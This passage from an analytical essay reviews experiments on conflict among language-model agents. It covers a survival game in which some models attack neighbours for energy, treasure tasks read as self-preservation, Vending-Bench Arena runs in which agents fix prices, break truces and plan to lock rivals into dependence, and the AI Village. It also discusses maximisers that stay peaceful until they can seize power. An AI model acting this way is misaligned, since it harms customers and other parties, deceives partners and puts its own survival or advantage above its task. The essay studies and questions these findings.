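| GPT-4o | 83 | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 83 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Some attackers announced what they were doing. One wrote to its victim: "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." In many other trials, the two agents searched for energy together until both died.

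Masumori and Ikegami see evidence that models pick up a survival instinct from human writing, and they say that larger models are more aggressive. The table gives little support to the second claim, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, and the smaller of the two Gemini models attacked as often as the larger one under the original prompt. Every percentage is also a multiple of one-sixth, so there may have been as few as six trials per condition. The setup also encouraged conflict, because the prompt listed "attack and kill" among the available actions and the agents could do almost nothing else about the shortage. Milder wording gave similar results in preliminary tests, but attacking was still an option.

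The effect of the added sentence is harder to reconcile with a fixed goal. GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83 to 17 per cent, although the energy, rules and neighbour were the same. An agent maximising its chance of survival would change its behaviour only if the sentence changed its beliefs about what was at stake. This could have happened if the model interpreted "game" to mean that nobody would really die. The model could also have treated the sentence as a cue about what kind of story it was in.

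Behaviour varied more in a larger world with energy sources and up to 60 agents. Over 1,000 steps, GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally. GPT-4.1 mini agents hardly shared, and once they had plenty of energy and the population had reached its limit, they mostly stayed where they were, while GPT-4o agents in the same surroundings kept exploring. The GPT-4.1 mini agents behaved more like collectors with a limited goal than like maximisers.

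In a separate test, the agents had to fetch treasure within 20 steps. GPT-4o always complied when the path was safe, but in only a third of trials when the treasure lay beyond poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied despite the poison. Masumori and Ikegami describe GPT-4o's behavior as self-preservation overriding the task. But the prompt warned that an agent stepping on the poison would "die soon", so an agent that cared only about treasure might also stay out, because it could expect to die before reaching it. The test therefore can't show whether survival was a terminal goal or an instrumental one.

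### Rival vending machines

Agents have more room for negotiation in Vending-Bench Arena, a business simulation by the San Francisco company Andon Labs. It grew out of a single-player test in which, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent must run a vending machine at a profit for a simulated year. The agent starts with $500, buys stock, negotiates with suppliers and deals with customers. In the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. According to TechFeed, they can email, trade with and pay one another, and they know that their rivals are AIs but not which model runs which machine.

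The results varied by model during 2026. In February, Futurism reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel to fix prices. In April, Blockchain News reported that OpenAI's chief executive said GPT-5.5 had beaten Opus 4.7 with cleaner tactics, though he was praising his own company's product. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less than its predecessors, and earned less. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three competitors to propose fixing prices. Fable 5 also planned to become a rival's wholesaler, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain".

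In July, Claude Opus 5 competed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and the others agreed. Sol then immediately cut its own price to $2.14, according to Reece (2026), a blogger who quotes TechCrunch's account.

Each agent can earn more by undercutting the others. Suppose 300 customers buy from the cheapest machine and split evenly when prices are equal. If all three agents keep the deal, each sells 100 bottles at a profit of $0.65 each and earns $65. If Sol undercuts the others by a cent, it can sell all 300 at a profit of $0.64 each and earn $192, though this advantage lasts only until its rivals respond. The gain is smaller if, as Sol had promised, there are enough customers for everyone to sell out anyway, because undercutting then mainly lets Sol sell sooner.

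Like the collectors, the agents had no one to enforce their deals, although they could expect to keep dealing with one another for the rest of the simulated year. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi. These counts are hard to compare without knowing how many truces each agent made, because an agent that makes more truces has more to break.

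Breaking truces wasn't clearly profitable. For the Arena results of 24 July, TechFeed gives final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi. Opus 5 had averaged about $11,182 over five runs on its own. Competition would probably reduce each agent's profit even if nobody cheated, so Opus 5's lower balance in the Arena doesn't measure the harm from broken deals.

Even successful deals could be bad for others. A cartel lets rival agents coexist by charging their customers more. Two collectors that avoided a fight by dividing up land where people lived would also be cooperating at others' expense. TechRepublic notes that Opus 5 paid only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs. Opus 5 also recognised that fixing prices might violate the Sherman Act, an American competition law, but later proposed similar arrangements anyway. This fits the earlier point that understanding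 a rule doesn't make an agent want to follow it. It also counts against Heylighen's expectation that a model trained on human writing will take decent steps by default.

The agents were judged only by their final bank balance, which pushed them towards conflict. TechRepublic suggests that an agent with a hard profit target may also learn that complaining changes nothing. The agents' goals differed only in whose account the money went to, so they were competing for the same thing, like the apple gatherers, though unlike them they could talk.

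Models given the same instruction behaved differently. Some proposed cartels, some joined them reluctantly, and others did not use deception. Some of this variation may reflect ability, since a weaker planner might not think of a cartel. But Andon Labs connects Opus 4.8's behaviour with better alignment, so the instruction to make money was probably not the only thing guiding these agents. This supports Heylighen's view that language models have many values, even if some of those values are worse than he hoped.

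### Agents that choose their own goals

The AI Village, a public experiment by AI Digest, gives language models computers, a group chat and goals that take days or weeks. In June and July 2025 the agents each ran an online shop and competed to make the most profit. Claude Opus 4 won with $126, helped by many promotional articles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made eight sales by cutting prices, and Gemini never managed to list a product. AI Digest's summary mentions price competition and pranks by human visitors, but no attack by one agent on another.

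The clearest case of different goals in any of these experiments came in October 2025, when the agents chose their own goals for a week. One agent made generative art, another compiled news, and another built a program that used NASA material. Their main difficulty was using their computers, and they often mistook their own misclicks for software bugs. The following week, when each had to build a personal website, Claude 3.7 Sonnet built one for Grok 4, which had been stuck for days.

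Agents with different goals therefore coexisted and sometimes helped each other. But making art didn't use up anything the news digest needed, so their situation resembled the world with 200 units of energy rather than the one with 100. None of the agents had much power to harm another. A language model also wrote the summaries, and AI Digest warns that they may contain mistakes.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI agents under test had acted together in July. The incident is relevant to how well agents can coordinate, but it provides little evidence about agents with different goals because these agents had been working on similar tasks.

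### Far more capable maximisers

None of these experiments tests the collectors' whole problem. The Arena has scarce customers and negotiation, but its agents all pursue money. The Village's agents had different goals but little to compete for. Apple-Pear's agents had different tastes and a shared supply, but they were small networks playing a simple game. Harris and Suo's grids gave agents independent goals, but the rewards themselves made each agent care where the other stood.

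A closer test would reward one agent only for making stamps and another only for making caps, with both drawing energy from one store. Researchers could start with enough energy for both and gradually reduce it. If the earlier reasoning is right, raids should be rare at first and become more common as energy runs short. Letting the agents exchange messages would show whether they could agree on how to divide the energy. Adding contracts that the software enforces would show whether they fought because they couldn't trust each other. Each agent would have to learn its goal in training, because a goal given in a prompt would compete with everything else a language model has learned.

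Even then, the results would not transfer directly to machines that could plan far better. Such machines might be able to verify promises or build a merged agent, neither of which the Arena allows. The tests in which programs read each other's code come closer to this, though in small games. Better planners might also find ways to cheat that present agents miss. Network size had opposite effects in Leibo and colleagues' two games, so greater ability may not always have the same effect.

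The experiments also don't offer agents the prize that matters most in the theory, near-absolute power. An agent in the Arena can win a year's trade, but it can't take over the building, eliminate its rivals and prevent new ones from arriving. Its behaviour therefore gives little indication of what it would do if it had a good chance of gaining such power. By Shulman's reasoning, a maximiser that expected to lose a fight would also keep the peace, so a weak agent's peaceful conduct doesn't show whether it values peace or is waiting until it can win.

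Evidence of conflict is somewhat more informative. The apple gatherers attacked each other without any reward for attacking, and GPT-5.6 Sol broke an agreement it had proposed. These cases show that shortages and unenforced promises can cause conflict between real AI agents, even ones far less single-minded than the stamp collector. We can't infer from them how often two maximisers would fight, because that depends on the odds, the losses and the means of enforcement, which the experiments fixed in advance.
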